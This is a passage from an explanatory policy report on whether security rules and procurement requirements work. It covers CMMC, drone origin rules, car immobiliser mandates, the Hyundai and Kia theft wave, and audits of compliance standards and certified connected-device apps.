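
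Pentagon officials decide which level a contract requires, and a company without that level can't win the contract. An outside assessor reads the company's policies and technical records, interviews employees and tests some of its defences.

A drone maker could pass all this without anyone examining a drone. CMMC protects the Pentagon's information on the maker's computers. That makes the drone somewhat more secure, because a stolen design would help an attacker, but no assessor checks whether the drone obeys forged commands. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports a related complaint from Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, that CMMC is all about data and contains nothing about how to protect a manufacturing line, where an intruder could tamper with every drone a company makes.

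The Pentagon began putting self-assessment requirements into contracts on 10 November 2025 and planned to add outside assessments a year later. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced that it had suspended these and all later stages on 13 July 2026. The later stages had been due in November 2027 and November 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). Companies must still assess themselves and protect the information, and the government will inspect a few of them.

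The Next Web's *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* reported that Davies called the programme a "compliance checklist" in the suspension memo and would not rule out scrapping it. The Pentagon then asked for comments and received more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause. This is unsurprising, since many respondents would have had to pay for the assessments. In late October a task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

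### What CMMC costs, and who can do the checking

The Pentagon estimated that a small company's first outside assessment would cost about $102,000, of which $31,000 would go to the assessor. The rest is mostly the company's own time preparing. The US Small Business Administration's estimates, which include the cost of the security itself, are much higher. Army Technology reports them as about $593,800 for a small supplier that needs an outside assessor and $388,600 for one that assesses itself.

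On these figures, about 65% of the cost remains without the outside assessor. Much of that presumably pays for protections that contracts have required since 2017, so it is odd to blame CMMC for it. CSIS points out that some critics confuse the cost of being assessed with the larger cost of meeting the standard. The pause saves every company the cost of the assessment, but only companies that would not do the work unless someone checked will save the rest.

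The shortage of assessors is a better argument for the pause. The Pentagon estimated in its rule that about 76,000 businesses would need an outside assessment, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In December 2025 there were 92 authorised assessment organisations with 633 certified assessors. Because certificates last three years, each assessor would have to assess 40 companies a year, even if each assessment needed only one assessor. GAO found that the Pentagon had no documented plan for the shortage because officials regarded the supply of assessors as outside their control and intended to issue waivers instead. GAO objected that enough waivers would defeat the purpose of the programme.

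Large contractors made the shortage worse. Many demanded Level 2 from subcontractors whose work didn't involve sensitive information, in case it did later. This is sensible for the large contractor, which bears the risk of a leak, but a small firm making drone propellers might have to spend $100,000 to keep one customer. Firms new to defence must also pay before they win their first contract, whereas established suppliers can often recover the cost from existing work. Congress was considering a $50 million grant programme, which would cover the full costs of 84 companies at the Small Business Administration's figure.

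Davies argued that CMMC was driving small companies out of defence work. Comparing the number of bidders in purchasing records before and after November 2025 could test this, but no published study has done so.

### How far to trust the scores

Companies report their compliance with the 110 requirements as a score from −203 to 110. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, reported 104. Later, a consultant it had hired put the true score at −142. The company left the old score in place for almost another year, and in March 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle a fraud case brought by a whistleblower and the Justice Department.

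One case doesn't show how common such errors are. However, Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reports that contractors question the accuracy of their own self-assessment scores, even though the average has reached a record high.

A 2025 audit by the Pentagon's inspector general concluded that the department had not properly checked whether outside assessment organisations were eligible before authorising them, according to Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026). Among other things, the inspector general wanted the accreditation body to verify that each organisation employed its certified assessors. Organisations that failed this check would lose their authorisation. Companies also choose their own assessor from an online marketplace, so they can look for a lenient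 one.

The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, says there is "absolutely no substitute" for outside verification. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but self-assessment does have a bad record. It is unclear whether outside assessment does better. In 2021 GAO warned that without measures of outcomes the Pentagon would struggle to tell whether CMMC was improving security. The Pentagon has since developed some, but no published study compares break-ins at certified and uncertified contractors. Researchers could use the suspension to compare companies assessed just before July 2026 with similar ones whose assessments the Pentagon cancelled, though they would have to allow for the likelihood that more careful companies sought certification early.

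### Software attestations

Under a 2022 policy from the White House budget office, US federal agencies could use new software only if the producer attested to following secure development practices based on NIST guidance. From 2024, producers used a common form, signed by the chief executive or a delegate. The form covered practices such as protecting the computers used to build the software and checking code for flaws. The policy counted firmware as software, so it could apply to the control software in a federal agency's drones.

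A statement of compliance is easy to sign, and a false one can lead to a fraud case like MORSECORP's, but agencies mostly had to take the signature on trust. In January 2025 President Biden ordered officials to prepare contract rules that would make producers submit supporting evidence. President Trump cancelled that instruction in June, before the rules existed.

In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the 2022 policy. Agencies may still ask for the form or for a software bill of materials, but each now decides what evidence it needs, for hardware as well as software. An agency that flies drones over dams can therefore ask for more evidence than an agency that uses them to photograph car parks. But a small drone maker may have to answer a different questionnaire for each agency, and an agency with no security engineers may ask for very little.

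No published study measured whether software from producers who signed the form had fewer flaws, so the budget office had no better evidence for dropping the requirement than for imposing it.

### The Cyber Resilience Act's procurement clause

The EU, by contrast, has placed a duty on buyers. Article 5 of the Cyber Resilience Act requires member countries to ensure that public purchasers consider a product's compliance with the Act's security requirements, including the maker's ability to handle flaws. The clause applies from 11 December 2027, so no purchasing records can yet show its effect.

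This duty is weak because Article 5 sets no minimum weight for security and no pass mark. A buyer could probably satisfy it by checking that each bidder has declared compliance, which any drone covered by the Act and newly placed on the market after that date must have anyway. Bids A and B would both include a declaration, so the clause would not help the buyer choose between them unless the buyer asked for the evidence behind it, such as test reports or the maker's record of fixing flaws.

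Article 5 also confirms that countries may impose extra security requirements when they buy products for specific purposes, such as defence, provided the requirements are necessary and proportionate. A defence ministry could therefore demand the physical tokens or separate controllers that the Act leaves to the maker's judgement.

### American rules on foreign drones

DJI, a Chinese company, sells most of the drones used in the United States. In 2019 Congress barred the Pentagon from buying drones with certain Chinese components, including flight controllers, radios and cameras. Military units then needed to know what they could buy, and in 2020 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit published Blue UAS, a list of five approved models.

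To get a drone onto the Blue UAS list, its maker has to show where the components come from and submit the drone to a security evaluation. The list has grown to dozens of drones and components. The Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees the Pentagon's contracts, now runs the list, and outside assessors can do some of the checking.

The American Security Drone Act, passed in December 2023, extended the restrictions to the rest of the federal government. Agencies may not buy drones from companies that have ties to the Chinese government or appear on certain American sanctions lists. Since 22 December 2025 they have generally been barred from flying the ones they already own, and states and cities can't use federal grants to buy them. There are exemptions for purposes such as research, but a maker cannot qualify for one by passing a security test. The main restrictions expire in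 December 2028.

In December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorise radio equipment before anyone can sell it, stopped authorising new models of foreign-made drones and their critical components. The restriction applies to private as well as public buyers, and to makers from allied countries as well as Chinese ones. Models already authorised can stay on sale. In January 2026, the FCC exempted drones and components until 1 January 2027 if they are on the Blue UAS list or have enough American content to count as domestic under federal purchasing rules.

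Blue UAS began as a list of drones for the military to buy, but it can now determine whether a farmer may buy a new drone. This affects the private market much more than the list could have by setting an example.

### What happened to prices and supply

In 2020 the US Interior Department grounded a fleet of about 800 drones because of concerns about Chinese technology. The Financial Times reported in 2021, citing an internal memo, that the approved replacements cost eight to 14 times as much as the drones the department would otherwise have bought and had far less capable sensors. Those replacements were the first five Blue UAS models, derived from a design effort for the Army, so the gap has probably narrowed since.

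In 2023, Florida restricted its public agencies to approved drones. Legislators estimated that the drones police forces and other agencies had to stop using were worth about $200 million, and set aside $25 million to help replace them.

The rules also failed to end dependence on China. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the leading American drone maker, which relied on Chinese batteries. Skydio had to ration customers to one battery per drone for several months. The 2019 law's restrictions on components did not cover batteries.

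### Buying by origin or by tested security

A Pentagon report that became public in 2021 found no malicious code in two DJI drone models designed for government customers and recommended them for government use. The Pentagon then said that the report's release had been unauthorised and that DJI's products remained a threat.

Both positions can be right, because a clean test doesn't rule out a malicious update later. Only the origin rule deals with that risk, as it does for connected cars.

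Testing is much better at finding ordinary mistakes. In *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID*, Schiller and colleagues (2023) found 16 flaws in DJI drones, some of which let an attacker crash one in flight. They reported the flaws to DJI, which fixed them. American drones have ordinary weaknesses too. In 2024 the chief executive of Skydio, whose drones were then on the approved list, admitted to the Wall Street Journal that they had not done well at the front in Ukraine, where Russian forces jammed their radio links.

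Nobody has published a study that tests Blue UAS drones and comparable DJI models for flaws by the same method, and the Pentagon doesn't release its evaluations. The claim that approved drones are more secure therefore rests on the theory behind the Blue UAS list.

A buyer can reduce the risk from a hostile update whatever the manufacturer's nationality. The county council could keep its drones off the internet, store their pictures on its own computers and install updates only after other customers had used them for a month. However, waiting also delays fixes, and an attacker could write an update that behaves normally until a certain date. But the pictures are of bridges that anyone can photograph, and the worst likely outcome is that the council loses some drones or one falls on someone.

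If approved drones cost several times as much, the council is probably better off buying drones with tested security and control over updates. If they cost only 10 or 20% more, it might as well require approved origin too. An army has to assume that a hostile government will use whatever access it has, possibly on the first day of a war, so it needs the origin rule as well as the test. The American Security Drone Act applies the same origin rule to drones used at a missile base and drones used by park rangers to count deer.

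### Whether public buying can change the market

A council can put a new clause in its next tender without waiting for parliament or a standards committee, and supporters of using procurement usually cite this speed first. National schemes are slower. CMMC took six years to get from its announcement into contracts, and the Pentagon still assesses companies against a version of the NIST standard that NIST replaced in May 2024. The suspension then took effect in a day. A maker deciding whether to spend money on security over five years can't rely much on a demand that the next official may withdraw.

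Public buyers can also pay extra to protect strangers when private buyers won't. A council is accountable to the pedestrians a hijacked drone might hit, but it still has to be willing to spend its budget on protecting them.

The greatest potential benefit of public security requirements is spillover to other buyers. A maker that adds signed updates to a drone for a council will probably sell the same drone to everyone else. The best evidence is Simcoe and Toffel's (2014) *Government green procurement spillovers*, which compared Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard with similar cities that didn't. In the cities with the rule, private developers also adopted the standard more often, and more local professionals trained in it. Nobody has done a similar study of security requirements, and private buyers would find it harder to judge the security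 of what they were getting.

Something similar may be happening with CMMC. A Redspin survey, reported in MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*, found that most respondents were still pursuing Level 2 certification or already had it, and that their security spending had hardly changed. Redspin sells these assessments, so its respondents may be unusually keen on certification, and some may expect the requirement to return.

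Critics reply that public buyers are too small a part of most markets. No council will buy enough lawnmowers, for example, to change how Yarbo handles passwords. Buyers can partly solve this by pooling their demand, since a drone maker has more reason to meet one specification shared by twenty councils than a different one from each. Where most customers are private households, pooling won't be enough, and a general law such as the Cyber Resilience Act is the better tool.

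Another obstacle is that many public bodies habitually award contracts on price alone. Even a careful weighting for security is useless if only one company bids. The European Court of Auditors found in *Public procurement in the EU* (2023) that the share of procedures with a single bidder rose from 23.5% in 2011 to 41.8% in 2021. Badly chosen security requirements could raise this share further, which is a good reason to talk to makers before setting them.

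Buyers also need people who can check that they got what they paid for. The office running CMMC hoped that 70% of the relevant purchasing staff would take its new courses within a year, or about 113,000 people for the introductory course. By September 2025, seven months after that course opened, 267 people had finished it. It may be better for agencies to share a few skilled testers than to train everyone. The testers could try the ten most obvious attacks on each product before the government pays for it. One such test, trying to fly a drone from the wrong account, takes an afternoon.

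The complaint about protectionism is strongest against the FCC's exemption for drones with American content, because an entirely American drone can still accept commands from unauthorized people. Supporters can answer, correctly, that domestic factories protect against the kind of shortage Skydio suffered, but that argument is about supply and would justify a subsidy just as well. The exemption for the Blue UAS list is easier to defend, because a maker from an allied country can get onto the list by passing a security evaluation. The French company Parrot had a drone among the first five listed.

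## What happened when vehicle security became compulsory

An engine immobiliser stops a car from starting unless the car receives the right electronic code from its key. This prevents hot-wiring, which is starting the engine without a key by bypassing the ignition lock. The European Union has required immobilisers in all new cars since October 1998, Australia since 2001 and Canada since 2007. The United States does not require them. Immobilisers provide the strongest evidence that compulsory security can reduce harm, partly because owners report stolen cars to the police and insurers, while nobody keeps a comparable count of hacked robots.

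### Comparing cars by year of manufacture

A simple comparison of car theft before and after 1998 would be misleading. Theft had risen sharply in the early 1990s, partly because the fall of the Iron Curtain opened new markets for stolen cars. That rise may have prompted the rule, and might have reversed without it.

Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, solved this problem by comparing cars built in different years. The rule applied only to new cars, while changes in policing or in demand for stolen cars affected old ones too. They used Dutch records for 24 models from 1995 to 2008 and calculated a theft rate for each model at each age in each year, such as three-year-old Volkswagen Golfs in 1999. Their main equation was roughly:

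log(theft rate) = *β* × immobiliser + effects of calendar year, age, model and year of manufacture

Here *β* measures the effect of the immobiliser. The calendar-year effects control for anything that changed theft across all cars, and the age effects allow for thieves' preference for cars of a certain age. Makers fitted the device as standard to different models at different times between 1995 and 1998, so the equation can separate its effect from other improvements in a given year.

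Another security feature that reached each model at the same time as the immobiliser could still distort the result. Central locking and alarms were spreading in those years, but gradually, while the share of new Dutch cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20% to 100% in four years. Van Ours and Vollaard also excluded models such as the Peugeot 205, which was replaced by the redesigned 206 just as the immobiliser arrived, because thieves might have responded to the redesign.

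### Thirty-four devices for each theft averted

In *The engine immobiliser* (2016), van Ours and Vollaard estimate that the device reduced car theft by 40%, after allowing for thieves who switched to older cars. Fitting 34 cars with the device, at €50 each, prevents one theft.

The figure of 34 follows from the working paper's assumptions. Thieves had been taking about 0.5% of Dutch cars a year. For every 100 cars, a 40% reduction prevents 0.2 thefts a year, or 2.9 over a car's life of 14.5 years, which is about one theft for every 34 cars. That puts the cost per theft averted at €1,700. A British estimate put the cost to society of a stolen vehicle at about €6,600, so the rule returned nearly four times what it cost.

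The working paper reported larger falls, of 72% for cars with the device and 46% to 50% after accounting for displacement. Much of the difference may come from how the coefficients were converted. The paper presents its coefficients of −0.72 and −0.46 as percentages, but they are differences in logarithms. Converted properly, they give falls of 51% and 37%, and the second is close to the published 40%.

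Theft shifted substantially to unprotected cars. Once protected versions of a model were on sale, thefts of its older versions rose by about 30% on the same conversion, although this estimate is imprecise. This displacement made the national benefit grow more slowly, because replacing nearly all the old cars takes about 25 years. The working paper found no sign that thieves had turned to motorcycles.

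The device also protected some owners much better than others. These are the working paper's estimates for each part of the market, converted in the same way:

| Type of car | Example | Fall in theft |
|---|---|---|
| City car | Renault Twingo | 49% |
| Economy | Opel Corsa | 53% |
| Compact | Volkswagen Golf | 29% |
| Mid-size | Volkswagen Passat | 27% |
| Executive | Mercedes E-Class | 15%, too uncertain to distinguish from zero |

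Joyriders and people who wanted a way home after a night out tended to steal cheap cars, and most gave up when hot-wiring stopped working. Professionals stealing a Mercedes to order had better tools and more reason to persist. The rule therefore reduced theft least among the cars thieves most wanted, which had been about four times as likely to be stolen as the cheapest ones.

### Burglary-resistant homes

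The same two economists found a similar effect in housing. Since 1999, Dutch builders have had to fit new homes with certified burglary-resistant locks, windows and doors. Vollaard and van Ours (2011), in *Does Regulation of Built-In Security Reduce Crime?*, used crime surveys covering 9,784 households in homes finished between 1993 and 2005. Burglars broke into and stole from about 1.1% of the older homes each year and 0.8% of those built under the new rule. After adjusting for differences between households and neighbourhoods, they found that the rate was 26% lower in the newer homes.

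Burglars don't seem to have tried to break into new homes less often. When Vollaard and van Ours counted failed attempts as well, the difference between old and new homes was too small to distinguish from chance. The stronger doors worked by keeping burglars out once they had chosen a house.

The evidence for the Dutch home security rule is weaker than the evidence for immobilisers. The fairest comparison is between homes finished just before and just after the change, but the surveys included too few of them to show a clear effect. The rule's benefits also exceeded its costs by a much smaller margin. It cost about €430 per home and brought benefits of about €460 over 75 years, so the costs would have outweighed the benefits if it had prevented 7% fewer burglaries. A uniform rule is expensive when most of the things it protects would never have been attacked, and the average Dutch home could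 expect a burglary only once every 66 years.

Vollaard and van Ours found no clear evidence that burglars moved to older homes nearby. One likely reason is that burglars could not easily see which homes had the stronger locks. Two earlier studies of hidden radio transmitters, which help police find stolen cars, suggest that it matters a great deal whether criminals can tell which targets are protected. American thieves couldn't tell which cars had a transmitter, so cars without one benefited too. In Mexico, Ford advertised which of its models had one, and thieves stole more of the models without one.

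This finding is awkward for supporters of security labels. A label that helps buyers choose a secure robot may also help attackers choose an insecure one. If every new robot has to meet the same standard, neither buyers nor attackers have a reason to check the label, at least once the old robots are gone.

### Hyundai and Kia in the United States

Most car makers fitted immobilisers in the United States without being required to. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a nonprofit that analyses insurance claims, found that immobilisers were standard on 96% of other makers' 2015 model series, but on only 26% of Hyundai and Kia's. The two companies already had the technology. The California Attorney General's Office reports in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Settlement with Hyundai and Kia* that the same models had immobilisers in Canada and Europe.

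For several years this made little visible difference, and theft claims for Hyundais and Kias stayed close to the national average until 2020. Then videos on social media showed how to start the cars without a key. In the first half of 2021, theft losses in Wisconsin were more than 30 times their 2019 level, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute (2021). The surge then spread to other states. In some months of 2023, insurers received theft claims at an annual rate of more than 37 per 1,000 of the most vulnerable cars, compared with fewer than three per 1,000 for cars of all makes.

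The cars hadn't changed, but many more people had learned how to steal them. Years without an attack may mean only that nobody has published a method, not that a maker's product is secure. Pudu's delivery robots accepted commands from strangers, but nobody had published a way to exploit this until a researcher examined them.

A simple comparison with Canada, which had the mandate and the same models, would not control for differences in policing, where the cars' owners live, or how widely the videos spread among teenagers. No published study matches theft rates for these models across the two countries. Comparing Hyundai and Kia with other makers inside the United States has similar problems, because the two companies sold many inexpensive cars, whose owners may be more likely to park on the street. These differences could explain a modest gap in thefts, but are unlikely to explain a sudden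 rise of this size in cars that had been stolen at an ordinary rate.

The American figures also show that a mandate mainly affects the makers that lag behind. A rule in 2015 would have changed very little for nearly all makers other than Hyundai and Kia. It would have mattered for the models on which those two lagged, which were the cars thieves later stole.

### What the software fix achieved

In February 2023, Hyundai and Kia began offering free software that lets a car start only if a key is in the ignition. It works only if the driver locks the doors with the key fob. By the end of 2024, about 40% of the eligible cars had it. The insurance institute compared them with eligible cars that didn't:

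| Change in claims for cars with the fix | Data for 2023 | Data for 2023 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All theft, including parts and contents | −53% | −46% |
| Theft of the whole car | −64% | −52% |
| Vandalism | +61% | +50% |

The first column comes from the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses associated with the anti-theft software* (2024), and the second from its latest bulletin on the fix, published under the same title in May 2025. Thefts of cars without the fix were also falling quickly by late 2024, perhaps because thieves had lost interest in both brands. That narrows the gap between cars with and without the fix, so the decline from the first column to the second does not necessarily mean that the software stopped working.

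Vandalism probably rose because thieves broke a window or the steering column before discovering that the car wouldn't start. According to IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles*, insurers received 11.7 theft claims and 9 vandalism claims per 1,000 Hyundais and Kias, at an annual rate, in the second half of 2023. If cars without the fix had those rates, the 2023 estimates imply about 5.5 theft claims and 14.5 vandalism claims per 1,000 cars with it. Total claims would barely fall, from 20.7 to 20. Owners still gained, because a broken window costs far less than a stolen car, but as with the Dutch homes, the protection affected the outcome of attacks more than their number.

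The institute adjusted for the model, the state, population density, the month and the driver's age, sex and marital status. It could not adjust for how careful the owners were. People who arrange a free security update may also park in better places, which would make the software look more effective than it is. But people are also more likely to install the update if thieves are active on their street, which would make it look less effective. Washington, D.C. had the highest theft rate for eligible Hyundais after these adjustments and one of the highest rates of installing the fix, so this second bias may be large. A randomised trial would have settled the question, but withholding a free fix from owners would have been hard to defend.

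Displacement may also distort the result. If thieves saw the window sticker on an updated car and stole another Hyundai instead, that shift would appear in the comparison as a success for the software.

Hyundai and Kia said the software blocked the method shown in the videos. According to West Side Spirit's *AG James Announces Car Theft Settlement with Hyundai & Kia*, a coalition of state attorneys general alleged that thieves could and did bypass it easily. Both accounts are compatible with a fall of about half. Under the December 2025 settlement, the companies must fit immobilisers to all future vehicles sold in the United States and offer owners a metal sleeve that protects the ignition lock.

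The makers estimate that this hardware could cost more than $500 million, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025). Factory-fitted immobilisers for the roughly 6.5 million cars eligible for the software would have cost about €320 million at the Dutch price of €50 each. The companies may face further costs from litigation over the thefts, which a federal appeals court revived in September 2026, as Leong (2026) reports in *Kia And Hyundai's Theft Mess Could Turn Into A $1B Legal Pileup*.

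In hindsight, leaving out the immobiliser was a bad decision even for the makers. This complicates the economic theory that makers omit a protection when it costs more than their own expected losses. Perhaps Hyundai and Kia made that calculation and got the probability wrong. Either way, the threat of liability ten years later has little influence on an engineer choosing parts today, whereas a mandate would have required the immobiliser before the first car was sold.

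Thefts of Hyundais and Kias have since fallen considerably. The two brands accounted for 21% of American vehicle thefts in 2023 and 14% in 2025, according to The Truth About Cars' *Car Thefts Dropped 23 Percent with Hyundai Elantra Most Stolen*. FI Showroom's *Fewer Cars Disappeared Last Year* (2026) reports that thefts of all vehicles reached their lowest level in decades. This wider decline explains part of the drop in Hyundai and Kia thefts, but it can't explain why the two brands' share fell.

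The insecure cars will remain on the road for a long time. *Hyundai & Kia Thefts Were Not Just for Kia Boys* (Walford, 2026) describes a forecast that thefts of the most vulnerable models in Los Angeles will stay above normal until at least 2042. Forecasts that far ahead deserve some scepticism, particularly as thefts fell faster after 2023 than many people expected. But the Dutch estimate that replacing a fleet takes 25 years also suggests that the problem will be slow to disappear.

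### How thieves adapted

According to Van Ours and Vollaard, European thieves who persisted after hot-wiring stopped working took keys from showrooms, restaurant coats, changing rooms and owners' homes, or hauled cars away on flatbed trucks. These methods take more time and carry more risk than hot-wiring. Thieves took about ten years after the rule to learn to reprogram a car's electronics so that it would start without the original key. In their working paper, Van Ours and Vollaard found that the device stayed about equally effective over those ten years.

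Keyless cars, which unlock and start when the key is nearby, then gave thieves an easier method. In a relay attack, one thief holds an antenna near the owner's front door to pick up the key's signal, and a device passes the signal to a second thief beside the car. Because the car exchanges the correct codes with the genuine key, the immobiliser releases the engine as designed, and thieves can take a car that fully complies with the 1998 rule in a minute.

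Carmakers responded with keys that stop transmitting when they lie still, and with radios that measure how far away the key is. Some thieves then changed methods again, and now pull away a headlamp or part of the bumper to reach the wiring behind it and send forged messages on the car's internal network indicating that a valid key is present.

Canada's immobiliser mandate spared it the Hyundai and Kia problem but did not prevent a wave of thefts in 2022 and 2023, when organised groups stole expensive SUVs, many of them keyless, and shipped them abroad. This fits the Dutch results, in which immobilisers stopped amateurs much better than professionals. The Canadian government later said it would update its vehicle security standards.

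The immobiliser rule prevented a large number of thefts, for €50 a car, during the decade or so it took thieves to find a way around it. Critics could rightly argue from this history that attackers always find a way around fixed product rules. But the rule is still useful, because amateurs as well as professionals can steal a car without an immobiliser, as happened with Hyundai and Kia models. The better criticism is that legislators left the rule unchanged for too long after thieves had learned to get around it.

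A rule that stated the aim, such as "The car must not start unless the key is inside it", would have stayed useful for longer because it would have covered relay attacks. In 1995, though, few people would have known how to test a car against it. Under a process rule such as UN Regulation No. 155, engineers should add relay attacks and forged internal messages to their threat analysis without waiting for a new law.

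### Models that left the European market

The most visible effect of Regulation No. 155 so far is that carmakers stopped selling some models in Europe. The link is clearest where the maker itself named the rule. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the European Union in 2024, along with most versions of its 718 Boxster and Cayman sports cars. Volkswagen had already ended production of its small Up. Thomas Schäfer, the head of the Volkswagen brand, said that keeping the Up would have required completely new electronics, which would have been too expensive.

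Press reports linked the withdrawal of several other old models to the deadline. These cases are harder to judge, because manufacturers might have dropped a model near the end of its production anyway, and a new regulation is a convenient explanation to give customers.

Whether a maker withdraws a model depends on expected sales and the cost of compliance, so the withdrawals don't show that the Regulation is removing insecure cars from the road, although some people cite them as evidence that it is. Suppose bringing an old model into line would cost €100 million, and the maker expects to sell another 40,000 in Europe at a profit of €2,000 each. It would earn €80 million, so it drops the car. If it expected to sell 60,000, it would earn €120 million and do the work. The cost of compliance may be high simply because the engineers who designed the car ten years earlier did not keep the records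 that an authority now wants.

Porsche kept selling the rarest versions of the 718 in Europe under an exemption for small production runs, and kept building the petrol Macan for other markets. Nobody has shown that the versions still sold in Europe were harder to attack than the ones withdrawn. Petrol Macans already on European roads also stayed there, and a customer who could no longer buy a new one might have bought a used one.

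The withdrawals show that the rule was costly enough to change makers' decisions, unlike a rule that companies can satisfy with a signature. They also show that part of the cost fell on buyers of small, cheap cars. Those buyers got something in return only if the cars that replaced the old ones are more secure.

No published study yet shows whether they are. The Regulation applied to newly approved types in the EU from July 2022 and to all new cars two years later, so different models came under it at different times. Researchers could therefore use the Dutch method to compare thefts of keyless cars of the same model and age, built before and after approval. A clear fall would show that the Regulation had reduced theft, but would provide little evidence about remote attacks on brakes or steering, which are too rare to count.

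### From immobilisers to autonomous systems

The immobiliser rule worked under conditions that few rules for robots will share. It required one cheap part that blocked the most common method of attack and that an inspector could check in a minute. There were many thieves, and they stole one car at a time, so a fall in thefts showed up quickly in the records.

A robotaxi has many entry points, and securing one leaves the others open. Its attackers may also resemble the professional thieves more than the joyriders, at least if they need to understand its software. But a published attack can quickly remove that need. The people who stole Hyundais in 2021 were amateurs who had watched a video, and someone could make an attack on a delivery robot just as easy to copy.

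The effect of a rule for robots would also be much harder to measure, so the rule could work very well for years before anyone could prove it. In the invented fleet of 10,000 robots, protection cut the yearly chance of a takeover from 5% to 1%. If researchers watched 100 such fleets with the protection and 100 without it for a year, they would expect one takeover in the first group and five in the second. Even if the protection did nothing, six takeovers would split at least that favourably about 11% of the time. The Dutch study, by contrast, could draw on national theft records covering 14 years.

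Some findings should apply to robots better than the 40% figure does. Buyers rarely pay attention to built-in security, so makers who lag may lose few sales until something goes wrong. Attackers move to older machines, which makes a long support period valuable. Updates sent over the internet could help, because a maker can protect robots already in use without waiting 25 years for their owners to replace them. Hyundai and Kia owners, by contrast, had to arrange to have the software installed, and almost two years later most of the eligible cars still lacked it.

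The immobiliser evidence therefore gives good support to cheap, specific requirements that stop a common attack, such as a ban on shared passwords like the one on Yarbo's mowers. It gives somewhat weaker support to a requirement for signed updates, because fewer people would attempt the attack that signing prevents. The immobiliser is a poor guide to rules that require a maker to assess its risks and manage them for decades, because the effect of such rules depends heavily on how well each company does the work and how closely the authority examines it.

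## What tests of compliant and certified products find

There is no count of hijacked robots, so researchers often assess whether security rules work by looking for flaws in things that comply with them. They have examined standards that organisations follow to the letter, phone apps with security certification, and robots on general sale.

### Gaps in the standards

*Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) examines what could go wrong in an organisation that did exactly what a security standard requires and nothing more. It covers three American standards: the tax authority's rules for agencies that hold federal tax data, the card industry's rules for businesses that handle card payments, and one of the compulsory standards for the electricity grid.

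Between three and six researchers read each standard line by line. They logged problems separately, then kept only those that all of them accepted. This left 148 issues, 28 of which they rated as high or extremely high risk. Four experts from partner organisations then assessed 49 of the issues:

| Standard | Requirements | Issues | Assessed | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
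| Tax data | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Card payments | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electricity grid | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

Many of the issues were simple gaps. For example, power companies had to keep event logs for only 90 days, although intruders can stay hidden for years. Other requirements made security worse. The tax rules forced staff to change their passwords regularly, which encourages people to write them down. The card rules imposed extra checks on businesses that used automated monitoring, so a business could avoid the checks by not using it.

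The grid standard had the fewest issues, which is partly why Stevens and colleagues considered it the strongest, but it was also by far the shortest. The grid standard and the tax rules each had about one issue for every four requirements, while the card rules had one for every 18.

The study's summary slightly overstates the evidence by describing all 36 confirmed issues as present in the partners' own environments. Two New York City officials checked the tax issues against a live network with about 150 users. The other two experts relied on what they had seen during years of assessing organisations, which also counted as confirmation. The experts mostly received the more serious issues, so the confirmation rate of 36 out of 49 can't be generalised to all 148 issues.

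### Why a gap doesn't make compliance useless

The audit counted the weaknesses that each standard leaves open, but not the attacks it prevents. Europe's immobiliser rule greatly reduced car theft, even though a car that met it could still be stolen with a relay attack. To measure the value of compliance, researchers would have to compare organisations that comply with similar ones that don't.

Organisations may also do more than a standard requires. New York City had a board that approved software changes and a system that raised an alarm whenever a new device joined the network. Both reduced risks that the tax rules left open. The grid expert thought several issues were less likely to cause trouble because companion standards, which the researchers hadn't audited, partly covered them.

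The assumption of literal compliance is plausible, since all four experts had seen auditors use these standards as line-by-line checklists. The grid expert added that power companies could be fined even for violations they reported themselves, which gives them a reason not to look for any.

The researchers also struggled to report what they found. They tried to contact the tax authority nine times in three months and received only automated replies. The organisations that catalogue software flaws said that standards were outside their remit. The card industry responded and extended its protections from the part of a network that holds card data to the whole network. Robot makers increasingly have an address for reporting product flaws, but someone who finds a flaw in a standard may have nowhere to report it.

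### Certified and uncertified apps

Most household robots come with a phone app, and an attacker who takes over the app can often control the robot. In *"Belt and suspenders" or "just red tape"?*, Mandal, Ami and colleagues (2024) tested whether certification makes such apps more secure. They examined 11 Android apps for connected devices, all certified by ioXt, an industry alliance with its own security standard. For comparison, they picked 11 uncertified apps from a collection of about 37,000.

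The researchers took the code apart by hand to look for ten common encryption mistakes, such as using an outdated method or trusting any server that claims to be the right one. They used software to help find private data that the apps wrote to the phone's logs.

| | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Apps with an encryption flaw | 9 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Encryption flaws found | 35 | 22 |
| Apps that logged private data | 4 of 11 | 6 of 11 |

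With so few apps, the difference between 35 and 22 flaws doesn't show that certified apps are worse, and Mandal and colleagues conclude only that the two groups are similar. They did not try to exploit the flaws, some of which might be hard to use in practice. They also did not examine the apps before certification, when the apps may have had more flaws. Still, the results fit the prediction from economic theory that a certificate will mean little when the maker chooses and pays the certifier.

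One certified app, from the device platform Tuya, had a weakness that appeared to be hidden deliberately. Its code assembled the name of a weak encryption method from pieces of the name of a strong one, so a quick search would find only the strong one. Three automated tools missed this flaw and together missed 13 of the 35 flaws, so a laboratory that relied on such tools would have missed them too.

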